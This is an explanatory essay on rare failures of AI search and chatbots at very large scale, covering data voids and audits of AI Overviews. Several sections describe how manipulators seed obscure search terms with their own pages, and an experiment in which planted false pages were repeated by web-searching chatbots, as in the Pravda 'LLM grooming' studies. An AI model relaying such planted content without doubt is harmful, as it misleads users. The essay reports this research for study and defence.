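# Should rare failures count more when an AI model serves a billion users?

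## Average scores, rare failures and the number of users

Companies that build AI chatbots and search tools test a model before they release it. In much of that testing, they grade the model's answers to a sample of queries (requests typed into a search engine or sent to a chatbot) and report the average quality as one score. This score is called an average-case metric, and it usually weights each query by how often people ask it. A model can do well on such a metric and still give harmful answers to a small set of unusual queries, because those queries make up a tiny part of the sample or are missing from it.

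This gap matters in practice because so many people use these products. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, have over 2.5 billion users a month, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users a week by September 2026, as Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, reported from the company's developer conference. Google's chatbot app, Gemini, has passed a billion users a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. With that many users, a failure that occurs once in a million answers happens every day. Whether developers should give such failures more weight when they decide to release a model is partly a question about measurement and partly one about values.

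The failure rate is the share of answers that are bad in a stated way, and severity is how much harm one failure does compared with an ordinary error. A system that fails more often can still do less harm if its failures are less severe. According to Google's *How we keep Search fast and reliable*, an average user would have to make around 150,000 queries before meeting an error in the search engine's infrastructure. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* puts Google at about 14 billion searches a day, so roughly 93,000 would fail daily. Usually, the only harm is that someone has to search again. A chatbot that gave a dangerous drug dose to a hundredth as many people would do far more harm. One can compare the two systems by their expected harm, which is the sum of each possible failure's probability multiplied by its severity. Tail risk is the risk from very unlikely but severe outcomes.

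### The long tail of queries

A few queries, such as the names of big websites or the weather, are extremely common, while a vast number of others come up once or a handful of times. On a graph of all queries ranked from most to least frequent, the curve drops steeply and then stays just above zero for a very long way. Statisticians call this a long tail. Unlike the tail in "tail risk", it describes how often people ask something rather than how bad an outcome is, so a query far out in the long tail can have an answer that could not hurt anyone.

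Google says on its page about how Search works that 15% of the searches it sees each day are new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) traces that figure back to 2013 and gives 25% for 2007. AI search has not changed the share much so far. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports a talk by Google's John Mueller, who had expected language models to raise the share but found on recalculation that it was still around 15%. This is a little surprising, since people write longer queries to AI tools. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional searches, and a longer query is more likely to use wording that nobody has used before.

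At 14 billion searches a day, 15% is about two billion new searches. This is only a rough guide to how many searches are rare. It includes new queries about this morning's news, which may be hugely popular by noon, and may also count misspelled versions of old questions as new. It leaves out a query typed for the second time in ten years, even though that query is rare.

The long tail makes some failures hard to detect in testing. Suppose a company draws 10,000 queries at random from its real traffic. If the 15% figure holds, about 1,500 of them will be new, so the sample represents new queries as a group. But it will almost certainly miss any particular rare query, and averaging over the whole sample obscures failures among the new ones. If the model answered one in a hundred new queries dangerously and everything else perfectly, its overall failure rate would be 0.15%. That would look small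 on a scorecard, but across 14 billion searches a day it would mean 21 million dangerous answers.

### Three things that people call rare

A failure can be called "rare" because the query is uncommon, because the output is uncommon or because the failure reaches few people, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

A rare query is one that few people ask, whatever the quality of the answer. The best-known example comes from the launch of AI Overviews in 2024, when users shared screenshots of absurd summaries. Google discussed the query "How many rocks should I eat?" in *AI Overviews*, its account of the episode. Practically no one had asked Google that before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. The overview drew on one of the only pages on the subject, a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished. Google called the query a data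 void, meaning one for which the available material is scarce, irrelevant or mostly unreliable.

A rare output is an answer that the model gives only occasionally, though the query may be very common. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so a thousand people who type the same question can get a thousand somewhat different answers, one of which may be bad.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Two versions of a product each answer a billion queries a day. In the first, users ask a popular question about painkillers ten million times a day, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. In the second, the painkiller answers are fine, but the model gives dangerously wrong answers to a thousand obscure questions, each asked by one person a day. Both versions produce 1,000 dangerous answers a day, an overall failure rate of one in a million. A tester could find the painkiller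 problem by repeating the popular question, since 100,000 attempts would produce about ten bad answers. To find the obscure failures, a tester would have to think of each question, but would need to ask it only once.

Neither version specifies how many people the failures reach. The thousand obscure questions could come from a thousand people or from ten people who each ask a hundred. The number of people reached can also change quickly. The question about rocks stopped being rare once people saw the screenshots and tried it themselves.

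### Multiplying the rate by the volume

If each query has the same probability *p* of producing a failure, *N* queries produce *N* × *p* failures on average. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion queries a day produce about 1,000 failures a day. ChatGPT was already receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day by July 2025, according to TechRadar.

An expected number of failures is an average over many imagined repetitions, so it does not guarantee that a failure will happen. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is exactly one. The chance of no failures is 0.999999 raised to the power of one million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The average is still one because two or more failures occur about 26% of the time, which offsets the cases with none.

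| Queries, at a failure rate of one in a million | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

The last column assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often cluster because many people ask the same badly handled question on the same day. If failures came only in batches of a hundred, a million queries would still produce one failure on average, though the chance of seeing any would fall to about 1%.

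The rate and the volume also have to count the same thing before they can be multiplied. In its 2024 post, Google reported that it had found a content policy violation, such as a harmful or obscene overview, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. A count of unique queries includes each wording once, however many people type it, so a violation on a query typed by a million people counts the same as one on a query typed by a single person. Multiplying this rate by the number of daily searches therefore doesn't give the number of people who saw a violation.

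### An average-case measurement of AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the most detailed public audit of AI Overviews, shows what an average-case measurement can and cannot reveal. For 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers searched Google for the queries it listed as trending in the United States, using a clean browser each time. Of the 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) returned an overview. A language model then split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98.

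The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on the remaining 1.4%. The true rate of unsupported claims may well be lower, because the program could not read social media and video sites. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site did have support there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages were another source of error, since their numbers had often changed by the time the program fetched them.

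The failure rate in the same data depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Of all claims, 11.0% were unsupported, but about 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Only 2.74% of overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 0.85% had no supported claims. Xu and colleagues call the 2.74%, which is 205 overviews, a "failure tail". Its size cannot be inferred from the 11.0% average.

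Even this tail comes only from popular queries. Google's trending list features queries that many people are asking or in which interest is rising fast, so the sample contains almost no rare ones. Just over half of the sample was about sports. Health accounted for 278 queries and 74 overviews. It had the best score of any topic, with about 95% of claims supported, but 74 overviews are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000. Queries of six or more words made up under 7% of the sample, yet 58% of them triggered an overview, compared with 3% of two-word queries. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to long-tail queries.

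Checking whether the cited page supports an overview can also miss false claims. If an overview repeats a satirical page about eating rocks and links to it, the audit's method would count it as a success. Support from a cited page is a reasonable stand-in for truth when good pages exist, but it is weakest for queries that have none.

A second test of AI Overviews measured correctness directly. The start-up Oumi, working with the New York Times, tested Google on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that 91% of the answers were correct in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. A Google spokesperson quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) said that the benchmark was full of errors and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".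 That is a fair complaint about the average, but even a sample that matched real traffic perfectly would miss nearly every individual rare query. Google's pre-launch tests in 2024 included samples of "typical user queries", and Google said that the odd answers that followed came mostly from uncommon queries.

Journalists used Oumi's result to estimate the total number of wrong answers, and their estimates differ a good deal. TechSpot arrived at more than 57 million an hour by applying an error rate of one in ten to all of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is what a 9% error rate yields if half of all searches show an overview. If only 13.7% do, the share Xu and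 colleagues observed, the total is about 7 million an hour. These totals differ eightfold, although the error rates are almost the same, because they assume different numbers of overviews. Even the lowest total is very large, but most of these errors are probably mild. One published example was a date that was off by a year.

### Three meanings of "count more"

The claim that rare failures should count more can mean three things, and a person can accept one of them and reject the others.

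The mildest version of the view that rare failures should count more is that developers should measure them at all. A failure that developers don't test for has no weight in the release decision, however severe it is. Weighting it by its probability and severity already counts it more than an average-case metric does. This only corrects an omission, so agreeing with it doesn't require a special theory of rare harms. The practical difficulty is finding the failures and estimating how often they happen.

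A stronger claim is that rare, severe failures should get more weight than their expected harm alone would give them. Suppose an ordinary error has a severity of 1. Model A makes a million ordinary errors a day, and model B makes 1,000 failures a day, each with a severity of 1,000. The expected harm is one million a day in both cases, so someone who goes strictly by expected harm has no preference between them. Someone who gives extra weight to severe failures prefers model A, and would accept a somewhat higher total harm to avoid model B. This extra weight needs its own argument, because the severity scores already account for the fact that an answer that puts someone in hospital matters more than a wrong date.

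In the strictest version, a company or a regulator sets a limit, say one dangerous answer in ten million, and blocks the release of any model that exceeds it, no matter how good its other answers are. If failures are only given extra weight, a large enough benefit elsewhere can still outweigh them. The effect of a strict limit depends heavily on where it is set. A limit of zero would be hard to meet, because at a billion queries a day even a model that fails once in a billion has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

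## Data voids in web search

Google called the question about eating rocks a data void, a term that predates AI search. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined it in May 2018 for queries, especially obscure ones, that return few or no results. He and the researcher danah boyd soon extended it in *Data Voids* (2018) to search terms for which material exists but is deeply problematic.

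The troublesome data voids are searches that return some pages, most of them irrelevant or unreliable. A search for "basketball" has an almost endless supply of good pages, and a search for a random string of letters has none, which harms nobody. Golebiewski and boyd's example of a quiet void was "Harrold-Oklaunion", the name of a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the name, and Golebiewski and boyd thought a newcomer could get a website onto that first page with little effort.

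### Why a search engine returns bad pages

A search engine handles a query in roughly two steps. It finds pages that match the words, then ranks them using signals such as each page's title and text, the links that point to it and the behavior of earlier searchers. For "basketball", the engine has many matching pages and plenty of evidence about which ones people find useful. In a data void, it has few matching pages, and it has little evidence for ranking them because few people have linked to those pages or searched for those words.

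The engine still has to put something first. Suppose it scores each page out of 100. The best pages about basketball might score 95, 93 and 90, while the best pages in a void might score 14, 11 and 6. The two lists look alike to the user because the engine shows the order but not the scores. In a later essay, Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never indicated to users that there was too little information. Their designers had built them to return "something, anything".

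Users seldom correct for this. On Bing, they went to the second page of results for fewer than 3% of queries. Most people also treat a high position as a sign that a page is credible, according to research reviewed in *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020).

Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest that shows how little it can take to reach the top of search results. The organizers announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes to whoever could get a page ranked first for it on Google. Search consultants filled the web with the phrase, but the blogger Anil Dash beat them with a single post by asking readers to link to it. The post was still Google's top result 15 years later. The same method also works for people who intend harm.

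### Five ways a void can open

The 2018 primer listed three types of data void. The fuller 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, listed five, distinguished by how the gap between searches and good pages arises.

Breaking news creates a data void when many people suddenly search for a name that almost nobody had written about. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Within hours, people coordinating on internet forums had posted messages on Twitter and Reddit tying the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa. They knew that search engines promote posts from those sites when nothing better exists. Newsweek reported on the rumor under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", and Google's results page cut off the last four words. These voids close as journalists publish more,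 but by then many people have already searched.

Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators introduce or take over so that most pages using them are their own. "Crisis actor" originally meant someone who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, conspiracy theorists began to use it for real survivors and parents, whom they accused of faking the attack. The phrase stayed obscure until 2018, when they used it against David Hogg, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. CNN interviewed Hogg so he could deny the accusation, and searches for the phrase soared. People who searched for it found conspiracy pages that had built up over several years.

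Good pages about outdated terms gradually lose their place in search results. Writers stop using a phrase before the public stops searching for it. Because search engines favor new material, a manipulator's new page can then rank above the old ones. EC and colleagues give "social justice warriors" as an example.

Fragmented concepts are subjects for which different search terms lead to separate sets of pages. People who search for "Vatican sexual abuse" or "Vatican pedophiles" want to know about the same events but may read quite different accounts.

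Problematic queries are disturbing questions that have long returned bad results, such as "did the Holocaust happen?" Historians have written a vast amount about the Holocaust, but most take its reality as given, so a denier's page can match the wording of that question better than their work does. A data void can therefore exist for a particular query even when its subject is well documented.

The type of void affects how easily a search engine can repair it. Golebiewski and boyd considered problematic queries and outdated terms much easier to deal with than breaking news or strategic new terms. A search engine can reorder pages, but it can't write the good ones that are missing. Removing the bad pages doesn't help for long either, since new ones can replace them.

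### Filling a void before sending people to it

People can encounter a data void by chance, but a manipulator can also prepare one. The manipulator first picks a phrase that few reliable pages use and publishes pages with that phrase in the title and text. Links from other sites, or space on a site that already ranks well, then move those pages up the search results. The manipulator spreads the phrase only after that, for instance on talk radio, in a Wikipedia article or on social media. Curious people who search for it find only one point of view. They tend to regard it as authentic because they found it themselves, according to *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2025).

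The gravest example in the 2018 primer concerns Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. In his manifesto, Roof describes reading the Wikipedia article about Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whose killing had become national news, and then typing "black on white crime" into Google. The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. At the time, few people outside such groups made pages using that phrase. Roof's account can't prove that the search caused the murders, and most people who typed those words hurt nobody, but the case shows why the number of people who make a query is a poor guide to how much harm a bad answer can do. After the murders, news coverage brought better pages into the results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase.

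Mannino and colleagues tracked the competition to fill one data void. In 2017 the name of Nellie Ohr, whose husband was involved in the investigation of Donald Trump's links to Russia, began to appear in conspiracy theories about the investigation. The researchers used Google's date filter to approximate what people would have seen at different times, and a language model sorted the top 50 pages into those that promoted the theory, those that countered it and irrelevant ones. They scored each side by adding up 1/rank for its pages, so a page in first place counted 1 and one in tenth place 0.1. Pages promoting the theory filled the results first. Opposing pages then rose, and the two sides alternated in the lead until the results settled after about two years, far longer than the hours or days that a breaking-news void usually lasts.

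Researchers use the term "search directive" for a message that urges people to search for a particular phrase. Some directives also control which pages the searcher sees. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) found people sharing links to the search "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com". The "site:" filter limits the results to that website, which had the lowest possible score on the reliability scale the researchers used. Google doesn't tell users that such a filter is active, so someone who follows the link may think they are seeing results from the whole web.

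### Obscure questions and contested topics

A rare query is not necessarily a data void. Someone may describe a common plumbing problem in words that nobody has used before, and the search engine can still find plenty of good pages about it. Not every void is a rare query, since a breaking-news void can draw millions of searches in an afternoon. Many voids are harmless. EC and colleagues mention "generously buttered noodles", a phrase from a newspaper's recipe comments that became a joke online in 2019. A bad result for that query could hardly hurt anyone.

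People can also believe falsehoods about a topic that has many good sources. The phrase "crisis actor" was a data void from 2012 to early 2018. Once major news outlets had published articles debunking the theory, a searcher would almost certainly have found accurate pages, and EC and colleagues count the void as closed. Some people still believed the theory. More or better pages would do little to change their minds, because they don't trust the sources.

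Researchers disagree about when data voids do the most harm. In the 2019 report, Golebiewski and boyd wrote that voids generally aren't a liability until something makes searches increase. EC and colleagues doubted this after comparing search interest with news coverage for several well-known voids. In each case, some mainstream coverage preceded the peak in searches, so many of the people who searched at the peak could have found good information. They suspect that voids do more harm in years when few people search, because those who do find nothing reliable and form communities around the false story.

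The evidence is inconclusive, because Google publishes only relative search volumes, and EC and colleagues couldn't see which results people got or measure what happened to them afterward. Their timeline for Sutherland Springs also counts against their claim about the quiet years, since the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa rumor only after searches had died down, though some smaller outlets were quicker. If they are right about the quiet years, however, a test that concentrates on popular queries would miss many voids when they are most harmful.

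### Google's warning banners

Google eventually began to tell users when its results were weak. Search Engine Roundtable reported that an early test version of such a message appeared too often. Google launched a version in the United States in April 2020, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips For Queries That Do Not Return* (2020). This low-relevance banner tells users that few or no pages match their search well. Google announced a rapidly-changing banner for breaking news in 2021 and a low-quality banner in 2022, which warned that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic".

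Google published little about when these banners appear, so Robertson and colleagues tested them from outside. They gathered search directives by collecting social media posts that linked directly to a search engine's results. This gave them 1.4 million unique queries shared between 2006 and 2023. They ran them all on Google from one location in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

In each wave, about 1% of queries produced a banner, and at least 98% of those banners concerned relevance. The rapidly changing banner appeared for two to ten queries per wave. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024 and none in September 2024. It was most common when the results included unreliable websites, and also more likely when the query contained words associated with conspiracy theories. It never appeared for a query that used a filter such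 as "site:", even when the filter limited the results to an unreliable website.

The low-quality banner also appeared inconsistently. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty queries produced the banner every time, 90 sometimes and 166 never, while five returned no results. The query "mrna prions", which consistently led to anti-vaccine pages, had a banner in 56 of the 73 rounds. Changes in the results explain part of this variation, but the researchers found no simple rule that accounted for every case, and a user could see a banner in the morning and none in the afternoon for nearly the same results.

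Better search results don't seem to explain why Google's low-quality banner disappeared. For the same queries, only 35.7% of the links from October 2023 still appeared in March 2024, and only 33.7% of the March links remained in September. But the average reliability score of the websites hardly changed, going from 0.782 in October 2023 to 0.792 in September 2024 on a scale from 0 to 1. For queries that had received the banner in both October and March, the average fell slightly between March and September, from 0.627 to 0.619. Williams (2025), in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google’s Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, adds that tests in several US states had already found no banners in August 2024, and that Google made no announcement.

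There is no public evidence that the low-quality banner has returned. Google's undated help page *Reliable results on Search* still describes it, but Google may have left the page up after dropping the feature. In its September report under the European Union's disinformation code, Google (2025) lists "content advisories" among its search features, but that passage repeats an earlier report, and the phrase could refer only to the low-relevance banner.

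Repeating the audit may now be harder. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools* that Google seems to have become better at blocking automated searches in September 2026. A month later, Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) reported problems with 5% to 20% of search results, depending on the data provider. Ahrefs has a commercial interest because it sells search data, but researchers who collect results automatically could have the same problem.

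### How common data voids are

Since Google's banners were so rare and inconsistent, Robertson and colleagues also estimated how many voids the company had left unmarked. They trained a model to tell results pages with a low-quality banner from pages without one, using a network that linked each query to the websites in its results. They then counted every page that the model placed in the first group with at least 90% confidence. As a simpler check, they counted pages whose websites had an average reliability score of 0.5 or less.

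| Share of results pages | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Google's low-quality banner | 0.021% | 0.015% | none |
| Classed as low-quality voids by the model | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |
| With an average reliability score of 0.5 or less | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |

By the model's count, low-quality voids outnumbered banners by about 58 to one in October 2023 and about 29 to one in March 2024. These ratios are uncertain because banners were much rarer in the full data than in the test data. In the test data, one page in four had a banner, and 92% of the pages that the model flagged had one. In the full data, only about one page in 4,800 had a banner. If the model wrongly flagged one in 200 of the remaining pages, its false alarms would outnumber Google's banners by about 24 to one. Some of the extra pages surely deserved a warning that Google failed to give,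 but the two people who checked this looked only at each model's 20 most confident predictions.

The reliability scores give a similar total, which is somewhat reassuring. But fewer than a fifth of the pages that carried Google's banner in October 2023 scored 0.5 or less, so the two methods may be counting largely different pages. It seems safe to conclude that Google left many low-quality voids in this sample unmarked, but not that the true number was 29 or 58 times the number of banners.

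These percentages also don't measure how often an ordinary search ends in a data void. Robertson and colleagues multiplied their average of 0.77% by an assumed 5 billion searches a day to estimate that people encounter 38.5 million voids daily, though they acknowledge that their queries don't represent what real users search for. Like Google's violation rate, the sample counts each unique query once, however often people search for it, so multiplying its share of voids by the number of searches doesn't give the number of voids people encounter. Suppose nine queries each get 1,000 searches a day and a tenth query, which is a data void, gets one. Voids then make up 10% of the queries but only about 0.01% of the searches.

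Each query was in the sample because somebody had shared a link to it, which people have little reason to do for everyday searches. Many everyday searches are navigational, meaning that someone types the name of a site they already want to visit, such as YouTube. These almost never lead to a void, so having few of them in the sample pushes the estimate up. Other features of the sample push it down. Most of the queries were in English, and voids may be more common in languages with less material online. Many of the queries were also years old by the time the researchers ran them, so any void that had opened around a news event had probably closed.

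Robertson and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, partly because only about 0.1% of their queries contained a conspiracy-related term. That is possible for the share of unique queries, but the true share of searches is probably lower than their figures, because popular queries make up much of the traffic and usually have good pages. Estimating the share of searches properly would require weighting each query by how often people type it, and Google doesn't publish those counts.

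## How chatbots and AI search answer in a data void

When a search engine finds only a few bad pages, it shows them as a list, and a careful user may notice that the list looks odd. A chatbot or an AI Overview turns the same pages into a paragraph. The model first decides whether a question needs a web search. If it does, the model writes its own queries, reads some of the results and composes an answer, usually with links. It can do this even when the pages are few or bad.

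*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe et al., 2026) illustrates the danger with an imaginary children's supplement called "Ulvexa". A seller makes up the name, publishes the only pages that use it and mentions it on a parents' forum. A parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children. A traditional results page would show a few unfamiliar sites and no hospital or health agency, which might make the parent suspicious. The chatbot merges those sites into fluent prose, which can look much the same whether it is based on one seller's page or fifty medical studies. The parent can still click on the links, but they show only where a statement came from, not that the search found nothing better.

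A written answer isn't always worse than a list of search results, because a model can detect that a claim contradicts what it learned in training. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results fared worse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, writes that the test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the false premise, but an attack on a famous monastery is not an obscure subject, so that result is weak evidence about how chatbots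 handle data voids.

### Inventing an answer from memory

A chatbot can also give a false answer without reading a bad page. If its training data held little about a subject and it doesn't search, it may generate a plausible but false answer, an error people usually call a hallucination. Scarce material makes both kinds of error more likely, so they are easy to confuse.

When someone asks for the dose of an obscure drug, a model that answers from memory might make up a number that appears nowhere on the web, while a model that searches might copy a wrong number from the only page that mentions the drug. Anyone can trace the copied number to its page, and a better page might correct it. Fixing the made-up number has to involve changing the model, for example by training it to answer "I don't know". An audit like the one by Xu and colleagues would catch only the made-up number.

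### An experiment with 56 artificial voids

Guerra and colleagues ran the most direct test of how web-searching models behave in data voids. They invented harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. The claims covered all five of Golebiewski and boyd's types of void. To confirm that a void existed, the researchers asked ChatGPT about each claim and generally kept it only if the model searched the web and reported little or no information, which left 56 of the 90 claims they had drafted. They then published one page about each remaining claim, containing invented names and figures that they could recognize if a chatbot repeated them.

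Twenty-five days later, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, and got 504 answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content without a link or merely listed it as a source. 31% of attempts succeeded, nearly all of them through citations. Success depended heavily on where the page was.

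| Location of the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New website that Google had indexed | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New website left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 31% depends partly on where the researchers put the false pages. They put 15 of the 56 on the hard-to-find sites, where no attempt succeeded. Without those pages, the rate was 42.3%. Neither figure estimates how often real users meet such content, since the researchers wrote both the pages and the questions that led to them.

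The success rate also overstates how often a model misled the user. In seven answers, the page appeared only in the list of sources. Another 40 used or cited its content with some warning, for example that other sources didn't confirm it. The remaining 109, or 22% of all answers, passed on the content without expressing any doubt.

Users could do little to protect themselves by asking skeptically. Skeptical questions had a success rate of 28%, compared with 31% for neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Among answers that used or cited the false page, warnings were more common when the question was skeptical (18 of 44) than when it was neutral (8 of 50). Adding more of the false page's vocabulary to a neutral question raised the success rate to between 37% and 40% for all three models.

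Claims tied to recent events succeeded most often, and loaded questions about conspiracies least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may trigger the models' safeguards, but they didn't test this. The result for recent events fits an earlier observation from real news by NewsGuard (2025), whose June 2025 audit found that chatbots struggled when reliable reports were scarce or arrived after the false ones.

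When the researchers checked before publishing their pages, ChatGPT said it could find little or nothing on most of these topics. Once a single page existed, ChatGPT often used it, usually without a warning. It could evidently detect an empty data void, but was much worse at detecting one that contained a single unsupported page.

The experiment can't show how much more vulnerable chatbots are in a data void than elsewhere, because it included no well-documented topics for comparison. It may also understate what a determined manipulator could achieve, since several pages that seemed to confirm one another might be more convincing than a single page.

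### The dispute over Russian disinformation

Researchers disagree about whether propaganda reaches chatbots through data voids or through a deliberate effort to influence AI models. The dispute is about the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was publishing for AI models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The models might be trained on the articles or find them through search. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated them.

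For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in April 2025, about a month after NewsGuard's report. Only 5% of answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. These links appeared only for narrow questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, so the researchers thought data voids explained them better than grooming did.

That October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, published a third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). In the audit, 18% of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state.

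| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Different questions | 45 | 13 | 15, each in five languages |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| What counted | Repeating a false claim, even with a caveat | Confirming a false claim | Citing a Russian state-attributed source |
| Share of answers | 34% | 5% | 18% |
| Links to the Pravda network | In 12% of answers | In 8% of answers | Two links in total |

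The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 34% and 5%. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: an "innocent" prompt asked neutrally, a "leading" one assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Four of the ten chatbots repeated a claim when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. But 150 of the 450 answers were responses to malign prompts, and these could include nearly all of the 151 that repeated a false claim. The combined rate is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

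A small change in wording may matter too. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six repeated the falsehood, although Ukraine's president had never banned Trump's social media platform. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no before the explanation. The yes-or-no wording prompts a chatbot to check whether there was a ban instead of just explaining why it happened.

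The scoring rules also differed. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had mixed repeated claims with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. That objection seems too harsh, because NewsGuard put answers that refuted the claim in a separate category. But it counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", and some of those answers might have passed the other study's test. Counting links to Pravda sites requires much less judgment, and the two studies are fairly close on that measure, at 12% and 8%.

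The 416 answers in the smaller study came from only 13 questions. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to each chatbot eight times, four in Britain and four in Switzerland. Apart from Gemini, the chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict on a claim each time, so the repetitions added little information. The average therefore depends largely on which 13 questions were chosen.

The overall rate of 8% averages over large differences between questions. Three questions concerned broad, widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to a Pravda site. All 34 answers with such links were responses to five of the ten narrower questions, and Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of them. On three obscure questions, including one about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, Copilot linked to a Pravda site every time.

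Data voids explain these links better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. It may have relied on other bad pages or answered from memory. Alyukov and colleagues couldn't rule out hallucination, but considered it less likely because they saw no made-up links and several chatbots made the same mistake on the same question. The second reason is weak, since chatbots that have to answer yes or no can easily agree by chance.

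The other 30 answers with a Pravda link didn't support the false claim, but ten of them presented it as a matter of conflicting reports. Only one said outright that Pravda was known for spreading disinformation.

The ISD audit measured how often chatbots cited Russian state sources. A chatbot can do this without repeating a falsehood, for example by citing the Russian foreign ministry to report accurately what it had said. Here too, the rate depended on phrasing, rising from 11% of answers to neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Citations were most common for questions about Ukraine's military recruitment. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may explain the differences between topics, but the audit didn't measure how much reliable material each topic had. Chatbots were still citing an outlet under EU sanctions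 in July 2026, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

The two Pravda links in the ISD audit may understate the network's influence, because counting links can miss material that arrives by another route. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 and instead used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The change can't have been complete, since Alyukov and colleagues found Copilot linking to the websites in late April.

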